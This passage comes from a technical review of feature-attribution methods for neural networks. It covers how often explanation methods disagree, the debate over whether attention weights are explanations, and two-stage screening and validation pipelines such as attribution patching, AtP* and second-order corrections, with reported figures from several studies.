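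On the news items, they used $k = 11$, a quarter of the average length. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, which they describe as disagreement on more than 90% of the top features. Random rankings of 44 words would score about 0.02, so a value just under 0.1 would still be well above chance. Gradients and gradient × input had a feature agreement of 0.61, compared with about 0.25 by chance. Among the gradient methods, IG correlated least with the others, but it still agreed with them more than with LIME or KernelSHAP.

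On images, agreement ranged from very high to almost none. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole regions, but only 0.001 between IG and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels. Other pairs of gradient methods also disagreed strongly. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the size of the scored unit explains the difference. That fits the evidence that single-pixel scores are noisy and regional sums are more reliable, but the methods differed as well as the units, so the comparison can't show which was responsible.

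### How people choose between conflicting explanations

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. All already used attribution methods at work, so they don't represent data scientists in general. Twenty-two (88%) said they almost always use several methods on the same prediction, and 21 (84%) said they often find that the methods disagree.

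The interviewees mostly described disagreement in terms of the top features. Of the 25, 84% said that explanations disagreed if they had different top features, 76% if they gave features opposite signs, 72% if they ranked the top features differently and 64% if they ranked particular features of interest differently. One recalled a loan denial in which bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in another. Almost nobody compared the raw scores, because 24 of the 25 thought that scores from different methods weren't comparable.

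In a separate online study, 25 researchers and engineers each looked at five pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network. They judged that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed in 68% of cases. This may understate the disagreement, because for each pair of methods the study used the defendant for whom the two rankings correlated best.

When participants saw any disagreement, they had to say which explanation they would rely on. In 38% of cases they answered "it depends". Otherwise they often chose by reputation. For IG, 86% of the reasons were that its paper was better or more recent, and one participant reasoned that IG "came after gradients and paper shows improvements". People chose KernelSHAP most often because they considered it better for tables or knew it better. For SmoothGrad, 58% of the reasons were based on the explanation itself. Some participants, for instance, preferred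 it because its signs matched their intuition, so they were judging plausibility.

Participants also described how they resolve such conflicts in their own work. In 86% of responses, they used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do. A few said they would try to measure faithfulness. For most of these people, then, validating with IG would mean adopting IG's result whenever the two methods differed, and never treating the screen's result as evidence against it.

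### Attention and the agreement test

The best-known use of agreement as a test of quality is in the dispute over attention weights. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if attention explains predictions, the weights should correlate with other measures of importance. They tested this on a BiLSTM (an LSTM that reads the text in both directions) with a single attention layer on top. They compared the weights with scores from leave-one-out removal and from a version of gradient × input that holds the attention weights fixed.

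They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of feature pairs that two lists put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For the loan example, $\tau$ is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Across their datasets, the average $\tau$ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, so 54% to 74% of word pairs were in the same order. Agreement between attention and removal was similar, from 0.05 to 0.44.

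For a simpler model, which processes each word separately before averaging, $\tau$ between attention weights and gradients was 0.48 to 0.84. Jain and Wallace suggest that agreement is weaker for the BiLSTM because it mixes information between words before applying attention.

A long text contains many irrelevant words, and their arbitrary ranking could lower $\tau$. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this, but point out that on all but one dataset, gradients and removal correlated considerably better with each other than either did with attention. They also concede that neither measure is ground truth, and that attention might agree with them on the top few words alone.

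They also argued that very different attention weights can produce nearly the same output. For one negative film review, the model's attention was concentrated on "waste", but a different set of weights, concentrated on "was", left the prediction unchanged at 0.01. Randomly shuffling the original weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. They found such alternative weights for many examples in every dataset, although much less often for texts that the model classified as describing diabetes, where a few words are decisive.

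In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) called the correlation results "convincing" and attacked the argument from alternative weights instead. Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights separately for each text, without asking whether any single trained model could produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also asked whether the models needed attention at all, by retraining them with equal weights on every position. This table sets their F1 scores (a measure of accuracy that combines precision and recall) beside Jain and Wallace's correlations for the two classes in each dataset:

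| Dataset | $\tau$, attention and gradients | F1, learned attention | F1, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes (hospital notes) | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anemia (hospital notes) | 0.42, 0.43 | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| IMDb reviews | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| SST film sentences | 0.40, 0.38 | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| AG News | 0.42, 0.35 | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.942 | 0.934 |

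The lowest correlations come from 20 Newsgroups, where learned attention added less than one point of F1. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that such datasets can't show whether attention explains a model's predictions. But attention helped even less on AG News, where the correlations were ordinary, so unnecessary attention doesn't explain the weak agreement in general.

They then trained whole models to match the original predictions while using attention weights as different as possible. On IMDb, one such model kept an F1 of 0.905 and changed the predictions by only 0.022 on average, while its weights differed from the original ones by 0.615 out of a maximum of 0.69. Even a properly trained model can therefore make nearly the same predictions with very different attention, though they found the effect weaker than Jain and Wallace's method had suggested. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations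 from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports a failed attempt to produce such models for question answering and for deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

Another test gave some support to attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter fed attention weights into a simple network that processes each word in isolation. On IMDb, this network reached an F1 of 0.905 with the original model's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the adversarial model's weights, so the original weights had picked out words that are useful on their own. The exception was the Anemia dataset, where the adversarial weights did as well as the original ones. The test shows that learned attention contains information about the task, but not that the original model relied on the highly weighted words for a particular prediction.

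Attention can also change when only the random seed changes. Wiegreffe and Pinter found large differences between seeds for negative cases in the Diabetes data, and *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) found extremely unstable attention on the same dataset. But attention was surprisingly stable on the SST film sentences.

Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, studied only tasks where attention correlates well with feature importance. They asked whether showing people the attention weights increased their trust in a model and reliance on it, and concluded that attention still failed as an explanation. The study measured people's responses, so it doesn't test whether the weights were faithful.

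### When every method fails the test

If low agreement with other methods disqualifies attention as an explanation, those methods should be held to the same standard. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, applied this standard to LIME, IG, DeepLIFT (which compares each unit's activation with its activation for a reference input) and two approximations of SHAP. They used a BiLSTM and DistilBERT, a small transformer, on 500 examples from each of five datasets.

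Attention's average $\tau$ with the other methods was 0.17, but the other methods averaged only 0.27 with one another, excluding pairs in which one method is built on the other. Their agreement differed greatly between the models, averaging 0.43 for the BiLSTM and 0.11 for DistilBERT. On SST film sentences, IG and DeepLIFT had a $\tau$ of 0.87 for the BiLSTM and 0.05 for DistilBERT.

Neely and colleagues conclude that agreement is unsuitable as a measure of quality. Using it that way would imply that at most one of the methods is close to correct on DistilBERT, without showing which one. The removal tests support their conclusion. On recent language models, attention averaged over the whole model usually beat IG, so a method that agrees poorly with IG can still be more faithful than IG.

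Their extended version, *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022), adds an objection to rank correlation. In one sentence about a film, the heat-maps looked alike and nearly every method highlighted "technically", yet the average $\tau$ was 0.01. When a sentence has one important word and many unimportant ones, the order of the unimportant words determines most of the score. Measures based on the top $k$ features avoid this problem, but they require choosing a cutoff.

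Neely and colleagues recommend comparing several methods and having people check whether the explanations match their intuition, alongside other diagnostic tests. The human check measures plausibility, which is no better than agreement between methods as evidence of faithfulness.

### Agreement between training runs

Comparing a method with itself across retrained models avoids the problem of comparing different formulas. In *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025), Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues trained the speech model wav2vec2 to recognise a speaker's gender, a speaker's identity, or the action, object and location in a spoken command, using nine random seeds for each task. Accuracy was at least 99% on every task, and the nine models almost always gave the same answers.

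For each of 36 pairs of models, one study measured the overlap between the top 20% of features for the same recording. Shuffled scores would overlap by about 20%, because the expected overlap between two random sets of $k$ features out of $n$ is $k/n$. Integrated gradients (IG) was generally the most consistent of four methods, ahead of plain gradients, but its overlap stayed below 50% on most tasks. LIME's overlap was barely above the shuffled level when it scored 10-millisecond slices.

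Averaging the fine-grained scores within each word didn't help. Masking whole words and measuring the change in output helped, but only for spoken commands, where the answer depends on particular words. No method was consistently reliable for identifying speakers, where the evidence can be spread over the whole recording.

Shen and colleagues take low overlap to mean that the attribution methods are unreliable, because they assume that models with the same starting point and nearly identical behaviour rely on the same features. That assumption may be wrong when a recording contains many redundant cues. Two models could use different cues and still give the same answers, and faithful attributions would then differ. High overlap wouldn't establish faithfulness either, since a method that always highlighted the first fifth of the recording would score 100%. Shen and colleagues make this clear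 by separating reliability from validity.

### What agreement can support

The strength of a second method's confirmation depends partly on the share of features it keeps. Suppose the method keeps $k$ of $n$ features, confirming every feature that matters and confirming irrelevant ones at the chance rate $k/n$. Confirmation then raises a feature's probability of mattering from 50% to 58% if the method keeps 5 of 7 features, and from 50% to 96% if it keeps 20 of 500.

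The larger figure holds only if the validator's errors are unrelated to the screen's. Methods with similar formulas tend to make the same errors, as gradient × input and zero-baseline IG appeared to do with the planted words on BERT.

In Neely and colleagues' results for DistilBERT, two methods agreed much more when one was based on the other than when both were meant to estimate the same quantity. Grad-SHAP is based on IG, and their average $\tau$ was between 0.39 and 0.55, depending on the dataset. Deep-SHAP is based on DeepLIFT, and their average $\tau$ was between 0.45 and 0.60. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP are both meant to estimate SHAP values, but their $\tau$ with each other was only 0.04 to 0.18.

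Disagreement between two methods is most informative when they estimate the same quantity. If Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP give very different values for the same model and baselines, at least one of them is inaccurate. If IG gives different scores with 50 steps and with 500, 50 steps were too few.

When the targets differ, both answers may be right. In the loan example, debt scored −0.50 in one list and +0.45 in the other. IG alone could produce such a conflict if it were run with two different baselines. If the applicant owes less than average, the debt lowers the approval score compared with owing nothing and raises it compared with owing the average amount. Krishna and colleagues cite later work by Han and colleagues, who found that the leading methods all fit linear approximations to the model, but over different ranges of inputs and with different measures of error. They suggest deciding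 what an explanation is for and then choosing the method that best serves that purpose.

When methods conflict, it therefore makes sense to check which baselines they use and what each one measures, and then to change the disputed features and rerun the model. The bank could run its model with the applicant's debt set to zero and again with it set to the average. Both results can be useful, and the bank doesn't need to settle the conflict by going with the majority of methods.

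### Averaging several methods

Averaging the scores of several attribution methods seems to avoid the need to choose one. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues, 2023) cites three earlier studies in which combining methods' scores improved results such as stability and pairwise rank agreement.

Some gain in stability follows from simple statistics. If $m$ methods have errors of equal variance $\sigma^2$, and each pair of errors has correlation $r$, the variance of the average's error is

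$$\frac{\sigma^2\,\big(1 + (m-1)\,r\big)}{m}$$

Averaging six methods reduces the typical error by 59% if their errors are unrelated, but by only 4% if the errors have a correlation of 0.9. Averaging also does not reduce any bias that the methods share, such as a score of zero for black pixels.

A higher agreement score is even weaker evidence, because an average by construction resembles the lists it combines. The average of two unrelated random lists with equal variance has a correlation of 0.71 with each list, even though neither list contains any information.

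Averaging also combines answers to different questions. In the linear example, plain gradients give $x_1$ 80% of the total score, and gradient × input gives it 9%. Their average is about 45%, which describes neither the effect of a small change nor the contribution to the output. The average also depends on which methods are included. Averaging gradient × input, IG and plain gradients effectively counts contribution to the output twice, because the first two methods both measure it.

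### Training a model so that its explanations agree

Schwarzschild and colleagues took a different approach and changed the model. They trained small neural networks to minimise

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,\ell_{\text{task}} + \lambda D$$

where $\ell_{\text{task}}$ is the usual penalty for wrong predictions and $D$ is the disagreement between plain gradients and IG, based on the correlations between their scores and between their ranks. Raising $\lambda$ puts more weight on agreement. They tested the method on three tables with six or seven features each.

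With $\lambda = 0.5$ on housing data, the pairwise rank agreement between gradients and IG rose from 87% to 96% on new examples. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, neither of which was used in training, rose from 56%, barely above the 50% expected by chance, to 79%. On electricity data, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, and the networks remained more accurate than linear models on all three tabular datasets.

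The starting figure of 87% seems to conflict with the strong disagreement between gradients and IG on COMPAS. Schwarzschild and colleagues describe IG as the average gradient along the path, so their version may have left out the final multiplication by the change in the feature. That would bring its scores closer to plain gradients and could explain the discrepancy.

The training objective rewards a network for having the same gradient at the input as along the whole path. This should make the network more nearly linear, and measurements confirmed that it did. But penalising large weights made other networks similarly linear and hardly improved agreement, so linearity does not fully explain why the objective increased agreement.

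To test whether consensus training had made the explanations uninformative, the researchers added random columns to the data and counted how often at least one appeared among the top five features. With consensus training, the rate fell from 11.8% to 9.1% for LIME on the electricity data, and from 43.1% to less than 1% for SmoothGrad on the bank marketing data. Random rankings would include a random column more than 98% of the time. The explanations had clearly not turned into noise, but the test doesn't measure whether they ranked the real columns correctly.

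Consensus training doesn't help an auditor explain an existing model, because the retrained network may rely on different features. It also makes agreement a weaker check on the new network, because it rewards gradients and IG for matching whether or not their scores are faithful. Removal tests can still be used, since the training objective doesn't reward any particular result on them.

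## Two-stage pipelines measured on a model's internal parts

The studies described so far compare screens with validators, but they do not run a screen followed by a validator and count what the screen missed. Some researchers have done this when studying which components inside a language model produce a behaviour. These components include neurons and attention heads (the separate sets of attention weights in each layer). Many of these researchers compute a gradient estimate for every component and then test the highest-ranked ones directly. They need a screen more than researchers who study inputs do. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron activations in a 70-billion-parameter model reading 1,024 tokens, and each direct test takes a separate run.

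### Swapping activations between prompts

The direct test is activation patching, which replaces a component's value with its value from another prompt. Suppose a model completes "City: Barcelona, Country:" with "Spain" and "City: Beijing, Country:" with "China". The researcher stores one neuron's value from the Beijing prompt, runs the Barcelona prompt with that value swapped in, and measures the change in the output. If component $i$ has the value $a_i$ on the first prompt and $a'_i$ on the second, its exact effect is

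$$\Delta_i = F(x;\, a_i \leftarrow a'_i) - F(x)$$

The prompts differ only in the city, so the swap mostly preserves what they have in common, such as the fact that the answer is a country.

Attribution patching estimates the same effect from the gradient:

$$g_i = (a'_i - a_i) \cdot \frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial a_i}$$

This is the internal counterpart of gradient × input, and it equals gradient × input with the sign reversed when $a'_i = 0$. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimates for every component. Nanda introduced the method in *Attribution Patching* and calculated that it would be about 30,000 times faster than exact tests of every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL. He proposed using it to generate hypotheses, then testing the top estimates with activation patching.

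### The cost of verified recall

Kramár and colleagues turned this suggestion into a measurable procedure. They rank components by the size of the gradient estimate, then test them exactly in that order. Their metric, called the cost of verified recall, is the number of forward passes needed to find the $K$ components with the largest exact effects, including the computation for the screen.

For example, suppose the three most important components are in positions 1, 2 and 40 of the screen's ranking. Finding the top two takes two exact tests, but finding all three takes 40, instead of the three tests a perfect ranking would need.

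False positives add only a few extra runs. Missed components are the harder problem, as with inputs, because the user doesn't know how far down the list to keep testing. The cost of verified recall doesn't help with that decision, since calculating it requires the exact effects of all components.

On Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, the gradient screen found the important components with less computation than any alternative Kramár and colleagues tried, including testing in random order and testing blocks of components together first. Most of the remaining computation was due to a small minority of badly ranked components, and finding only 90% of the important components took much less computation than finding all of them. The screen was only somewhat less effective when the two prompts were unrelated snippets of text. These results rest on just three pairs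 of prompts and two larger sets, because measuring exact effects takes a lot of computation.

### Two causes of missed components

The first cause is saturation in the attention weights. When only one position's matching score changes, its attention weight follows an S-shaped curve, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ measures the score's lead over the other positions. Suppose the swap moves $z$ from −6 to 6. The weight rises from 0.002 to 0.998, but the gradient estimate of the rise is only 0.03 because it uses the slope at −6, where the curve is nearly flat.

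Kramár and colleagues fix this by recalculating the attention weights exactly after each swap and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. In the example, the estimated change in the weight becomes 0.995, the correct value. The fix applies to queries and keys, the vectors whose match determines the attention weights. Applying it to all of them takes less compute in total than two forward passes.

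The second cause is cancellation. A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and the two effects can oppose each other. If the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, the total is 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, at −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, and the component looks a tenth as important as it is.

The second repair, GradDrop, computes the estimate once for each layer, with the gradient through that layer blocked, and averages the absolute values of the results. Suppose the network in the example has 12 layers and the whole indirect effect passes through one of them. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 1.00, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.01. These sum to 1.10, and dividing by 11 (one less than the number of layers, to allow for the zero) gives 0.10.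 The exact match with the true effect is a coincidence, but the component is no longer near the bottom of the ranking.

In Pythia-12B, GradDrop recovered three neurons that the plain screen had ranked far too low. Two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, as expected if direct and indirect effects cancel. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been among its indirect paths.

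GradDrop needs an extra backward pass for every layer, and it helps less when researchers average over many prompts, because a cancellation that occurs on one prompt often doesn't occur on another. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend using both repairs together, a method they call AtP\*, only for single pairs of prompts. For sets of prompts, they suggest the first repair for attention components and the plain estimate for neurons.

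### A bound on the largest missed effect

Even a repaired screen can discard components that affect the model's output. As with tokens, changing all the discarded components together will not reveal their effects if those effects cancel, such as 0.5 for one component and −0.5 for another.

Kramár and colleagues swap many random subsets of components instead. They estimate each component's effect as the average result for subsets that contain it minus the average for subsets that do not. In the example, if each component has a 50% chance of being in a subset, the subsets that contain the first component average 0.25 and the others average −0.25, so the estimate is 0.5, the correct effect. Every run provides information about every component, so the number of runs does not have to grow in proportion to the number of components.

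The researchers then choose a threshold $\theta$ and test, for each discarded component, the hypothesis that its effect is at least $\theta$. The smallest $\theta$ at which they can reject this hypothesis for every component is an upper bound on the largest missed effect, at the chosen confidence level. Unlike the search for significant features among many candidates, this test needs no Bonferroni correction, because it succeeds only if every hypothesis is rejected. The component with the weakest evidence against its hypothesis therefore determines the result.

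The test covered components outside the screen's top 1,024. In one case, the screen had missed a large effect, and the bound settled near the size of that effect fairly early. In another, the screen had missed no large effect, and the bound kept falling with more runs. For the set of prompts, the test took far fewer runs than exact tests of the top 1,024 components on every pair.

The bound assumes that the effects of components roughly add up. If pairs of components interact, the estimate for a component is off by the sum of its interactions times the probability that a subset includes any given component. Smaller subsets reduce this error, but each component then appears in fewer of them.

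### Components that stand in for each other

Both the exact tests and the bound concern the effect of changing one component on its own. That effect can be zero even when the component matters. Nanda notes that when a researcher disables a head in GPT-2 Small that copies the right name to the output, some other heads take over. As a result, an exact test of the disabled head understates its importance.

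Running the swap in both directions helps with some of these cases, because each direction can find components that the other misses. If either of two components is enough to produce the answer, putting one wrong value into a correct run changes nothing, but putting one correct value into a wrong run restores the answer. Testing each component this second way therefore finds both. If the answer requires both components, only putting in a wrong value reveals them, because correcting one alone doesn't restore the answer.

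Neither direction tests larger combinations. *Matryoshka attribution* notes that a complete account of $n$ components could require all $2^n$ subsets. Its method learns a ranking by gradient descent, masking many components at once. On a benchmark of which components can sustain a behaviour together, it outperformed every baseline tested, including rankings from exact one-at-a-time swaps, so a validator can measure each component's individual effect correctly and still not identify the best group.

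### Estimating the screen's error from curvature

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add a step between the screen and the validator. Their pipeline, Screen–Flag–Fix, estimates how wrong each gradient estimate is and corrects only the doubtful ones. For a change $\delta_i = a'_i - a_i$, the error is

$$\Delta_i - g_i = c_i + \text{remainder}, \qquad c_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta_i^{\top} H_i\, \delta_i$$

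where $H_i$ contains the second derivatives of the output with respect to the component. The term $c_i$ measures how much the slope changes along the direction of the swap, and the corrected estimate is $g_i + c_i$. The reliability score is the size of the correction relative to the estimate:

$$R_i = \frac{|c_i|}{|g_i|}$$

In one naming task, GPT-2 had to continue sentences like "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". One attention head that detects repeated words had an exact effect of 0.765 on this task, the seventh largest of the model's 144 heads. Its gradient estimate was only 0.174, which ranked it 27th, so a screen that kept the top 20 heads would have missed it. The correction was 0.230, and dividing it by the gradient estimate gives a score of 1.32, well above the suggested threshold of 0.3. Adding the correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and moved the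 head up to 12th, but the corrected estimate was still little more than half the exact effect.

On the S-shaped attention curve, a flag can be right even though the correction is too small. When $z$ moves from −6 to 6, the second-order term is 0.177, so the score is about 6, a clear warning. But the corrected estimate is 0.21 and the true change is 0.995, because the curvature at the starting point is a poor guide to the steep middle of the curve.

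Zhang and Wang also prove a bound for the pipeline. If it corrects every component with a score of at least $\tau$, the error in the sum of the separate effects is at most

$$\tau \sum_{\text{unflagged}} |g_i| + \frac{1}{6}\sum_i L_i \lVert\delta_i\rVert^3$$

where $L_i$ limits how fast the second derivatives can change along the swap. If $\tau = 0.1$ and the unflagged estimates have a total size of 2, the first part is 0.2. The second part is harder to pin down. Zhang and Wang estimated $L_i$ from three points on each path, which can only give too low a value, and the resulting limit on the remainder failed for 18% of cases in GPT-2 and 5% in Gemma-2-2B. In practice, then, the bound is not a guarantee.

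The score can warn of large errors, but it also flags many components without them. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of all components. These included 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than 50%, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large.

For large swaps, Zhang and Wang divide the change into several smaller steps and apply the correction at each step. The table gives the error on the five components with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects. In the factual task, the model completes statements of fact.

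| Model and task | Gradient screen | One correction | Five steps | IG, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M, naming | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| GPT-2, naming | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, naming | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | not run |

Five steps removed 82% of the screen's error on Llama's naming task but only 6% on Gemma-2-9B's factual task. A single correction more than doubled the error on Pythia-410M, where the swaps were too large for a second-order estimate.

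Zhang and Wang report that their correction also beats AtP\*, with a median error of 1.0% against 2.9% on Pythia-410M's heads. The comparison isn't fair to AtP\*, because they measured the outputs of heads, whereas AtP\*'s attention repair is meant for queries and keys. They also list their version of AtP\* as needing the same compute as a plain gradient screen, although GradDrop needs a backward pass for each layer.

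### The cost of scoring every component

Zhang and Wang report that correcting only the flagged components of GPT-2 captured 97% of the benefit of correcting all of them, with 28% of the computation. But the score and the correction use the same number, $c_i$. Flagging requires computing $c_i$ for every component, and adding it to every estimate then takes no further computation. Selection saves computation only if the second stage does something else, such as a multi-step correction or an exact test.

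The reported timings seem to leave out the scoring. For the connections between GPT-2's components, the screen took 1.6 seconds and the full correction took 5.8. The estimate for the selective version, which flags 7% of the connections, is 1.9 seconds. That equals the screen's time plus 7% of the extra 4.2 seconds, so it includes no time for computing the scores.

It takes less compute to calculate the second-order terms for all components together, in two backward passes. Zhang and Wang credit this batching for the method's ability to scale. However, each component's result then also includes its interactions with all the others. For example, if $F = ab$ and a swap would raise either factor from 1 to 2, changing $a$ alone raises the output by exactly 1. The gradient estimate is also 1, so the correct score is 0. The batched calculation changes both factors and gives $a$ a score of 0.5, which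 is enough to flag an estimate that has no error.

In real models, the interactions between heads are much larger than the individual curvature terms they obscure. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, compared the combined size of these interactions with each head's own curvature in Qwen3-8B. The median ratio was 5.8 for a set of 32 heads and 77 for all 1,152. A batched score for a whole model may therefore reveal little about any one component.

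### Integrated Gradients against the exact test

To use Integrated Gradients (IG) as a corrector, Zhang and Wang moved one head at a time from its value on one prompt to its value on the other. IG's completeness property means the scores for that path sum to the change in output, which is the exact effect of the swap. IG therefore takes many gradient passes to approximate a number that activation patching measures in one forward pass. With ten steps for each of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads, IG takes 10,240 backward passes per prompt, or about 25 GPU-days per task, while activation patching takes 1,024 forward passes per prompt.

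With equal compute, the five-step correction tied with IG on seven of nine tasks and beat it on two. Zhang and Wang also report that the correction had an error of 18.0% on Pythia-410M's naming task, against 18.5% for IG with 35 steps, which used 3.5 times as much compute. But IG with ten steps, which used the same compute as the correction, had an error of only 17.3% on that task.

Zhang and colleagues later timed these methods as second stages. They screened the 14,336 neurons in a layer of Gemma-2-9B and applied each correction to the 256 with the largest estimates. The error here is the total error over all the neurons, divided by the total size of the exact effects. These are the results for the naming task:

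| Procedure | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient screen only | 1.47% | 0.3 |
| Screen, then exact tests of the top neurons | 1.29% | 2.6 |
| Screen, then one second-order correction | 1.32% | 18.7 |
| Screen, then IG with 8 points | 1.31% | 147.1 |
| Exact tests of all 14,336 neurons | 0% | 125.2 |

Running IG on 256 neurons took longer than testing all 14,336 exactly, both on this task and on the other two. The three middle rows have similar errors because most of the remaining error came from neurons the second stage never examined. The times depend partly on the software. In a separate measurement on Qwen3-8B, one second-order calculation took as long as 15 exact tests, but the exact tests ran in batches of 16 and the second-order calculations ran one at a time.

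To make better use of 256 exact tests, Zhang and colleagues then split them into two groups. They ran 64 on a sample from the whole ranking and added the median error of the gradient estimates in that sample to every untested estimate. They ran the other 192 on the top of the ranking. This reduced the average error by 17–26% compared with using the same time to test only the top. The method also improved accuracy on models of up to 32 billion parameters.

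Calculating the adjustment from the 256 top-ranked neurons instead nearly doubled the error on two of the three tasks. Errors at the top of a screen's ranking evidently don't predict errors further down well. Adjusting every estimate by the same amount leaves the order of the untested neurons unchanged if they are ranked by signed value, so this method improves estimates of effect size more than it helps find missed components. Both approaches already found nearly all of the ten largest effects.

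### Lessons for input features

The accuracy of gradient screens on heads and neurons doesn't carry over to tokens. Nanda found that gradient estimates were good for small parts, such as the output of one head, and bad for large ones, such as the network's whole vector at a position. He expected them to work "terribly" at the embedding, because words are discrete. Removing or replacing a token changes its whole embedding. This is consistent with the nearly random results of gradient × input on Llama-3.1-8B in two of the removal tests by Jantsch and colleagues. An input screen may therefore need to keep a larger share of its candidates than a neuron screen.

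A 500-token prompt, however, has only 500 candidates rather than billions, so testing every token is often feasible. This weakens the case for screening, and for repairs such as GradDrop, because the compute used for GradDrop's extra backward passes could run many exact tests instead.

The random-subset test is easier to adapt to input text. An auditor could mask random sets of words, as LIME does, and use the results to put an upper bound on the effect of any token the screen discarded. The assumption that effects add up is riskier for words, because words such as "not" and "bad" interact. Masking many words at once also produces unnatural text. Replacing them with words from a matched prompt would reduce this problem, but it requires two texts that line up token by token.

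It is also easier on inputs to measure how many candidates the screening stage must keep to catch the important ones. An auditor could remove each token in turn from 50 reviews of 500 tokens each, which takes 25,000 forward passes, and record how far down the saliency ranking the ten most important tokens in each review fall. If catching all ten usually requires keeping the top 60, then keeping 20 is too few for the remaining reviews.

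## Two-stage pipelines measured on inputs

No published study appears to run gradient saliency first and IG second on the same inputs and count what saliency missed. Research on inputs also has no direct counterpart to the cost of verified recall. The closest work studies long prompts, where a language model answers a question using documents included in the prompt. Testing every sentence by removing it takes many model runs, so several groups have built faster stages that narrow the list of sentences to test or predict the test results. Some have compared these stages with the full removal test.

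### Narrowing a long prompt

*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) reports the recall of such a screen for a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on 1,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset in which answers combine facts from several Wikipedia passages. Each prompt contained about 41 sentences. The reference was the large model's own removal score for each sentence, which is the change in the log-probability of the model's answer when that sentence is removed. A sentence counted as important if its score was a statistical outlier within its prompt.

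The screen runs the same removal test on a smaller model. An 8-billion-parameter Llama is given the large model's answer, scores each sentence by removing it, and passes the top-ranked ones to the large model for retesting. Keeping ten sentences retained 85% of the important ones. Small models retained 90% of the important sentences when they kept half of all sentences.

This screen has advantages over saliency because it runs the same test as the validator, on a closely related model. The two models' scores had a correlation of 0.94, but about one important sentence in seven still never reached the second stage. Liu and colleagues advise that keeping three to five sentences or paragraphs is generally enough for this kind of task, which looks optimistic given their recall figures.

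The saving depends on the size of each model and the length of the text it reads. Scoring all 41 sentences with the small model takes 8/70, or 11%, of the computation of the full test. The large model then makes 10 runs on 9 sentences instead of 41 runs on 40, which adds another 5%. The pipeline is therefore about six times faster than the full test.

The large model processes only 9 sentences per run because the second stage deletes everything the screen discarded. This shortcut can create false findings. If two sentences state the same fact and the screen keeps only one, removing that sentence from the shortened prompt deletes the fact, so the sentence appears to matter even though removing it from the full prompt would change nothing. Retesting the ten sentences in the full prompt would avoid this problem and still take only about 36% of the original computation.

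Another screen from Liu and colleagues first removes whole paragraphs, then tests individual sentences in the paragraphs that mattered most. A paragraph's effect correlated at 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' effects. The team combined such shortcuts and reused stored calculations for the unchanged start of the prompt, which made attribution more than 300 times faster than plain removal. For the same computing time, their rankings generally matched the removal scores better than attention weights or gradient norms did. Attention weights were competitive on Qwen 2.5 72B, where they did much better than on Llama.

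Related systems trace an output back to passages in longer contexts. *TracLLM* (2025) adapts removal-based methods for this, while *AttnTrace* (2025) uses attention weights and reports significantly better results than earlier systems.

### An attention screen that misses a step

In *Learning What Matters*, Allchin (2026) tested attention on prompts where he knew which records the answer required. Each prompt held 32 short records. The question pointed to one record, which pointed to a second, which pointed to a third that contained the answer. He trained small transformers on this task, then trained a selector to keep three records and hide the rest.

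With the full prompt, each of the four transformers answered at least 95% of the questions correctly. When the selector was trained to imitate a transformer's attention at the answer position, accuracy after pruning ranged from 36% to 98%. With a selector trained on the known evidence, it was at least 99% for all four. On the transformer where the two selectors differed most, the attention-trained selector always kept the first and third records and never the second.

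The selector was only part of the problem, since choosing records directly by the transformer's attention gave 41% to 98%, whereas ranking them by the effect of masking each one gave 98% to 99%. The transformers had followed the pointers in earlier layers and at earlier positions, so attention at the answer position often covered only part of the chain. Tracing attention backwards through the layers recovered the missing record in these small transformers, but not in the pretrained models that Allchin tried.

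Accuracy on the full prompt did not indicate which transformers had usable attention. A screen's recall on one trained model is therefore weak evidence of its recall on another, even when both have the same design and training data.

When Allchin hid part of a chain, the model often copied the only value still visible and got the answer right. The kept records, checked as a group, can therefore pass a sufficiency test even if the screen dropped a record that the model used when it read the full prompt.

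### AT2: learning which attention heads to trust

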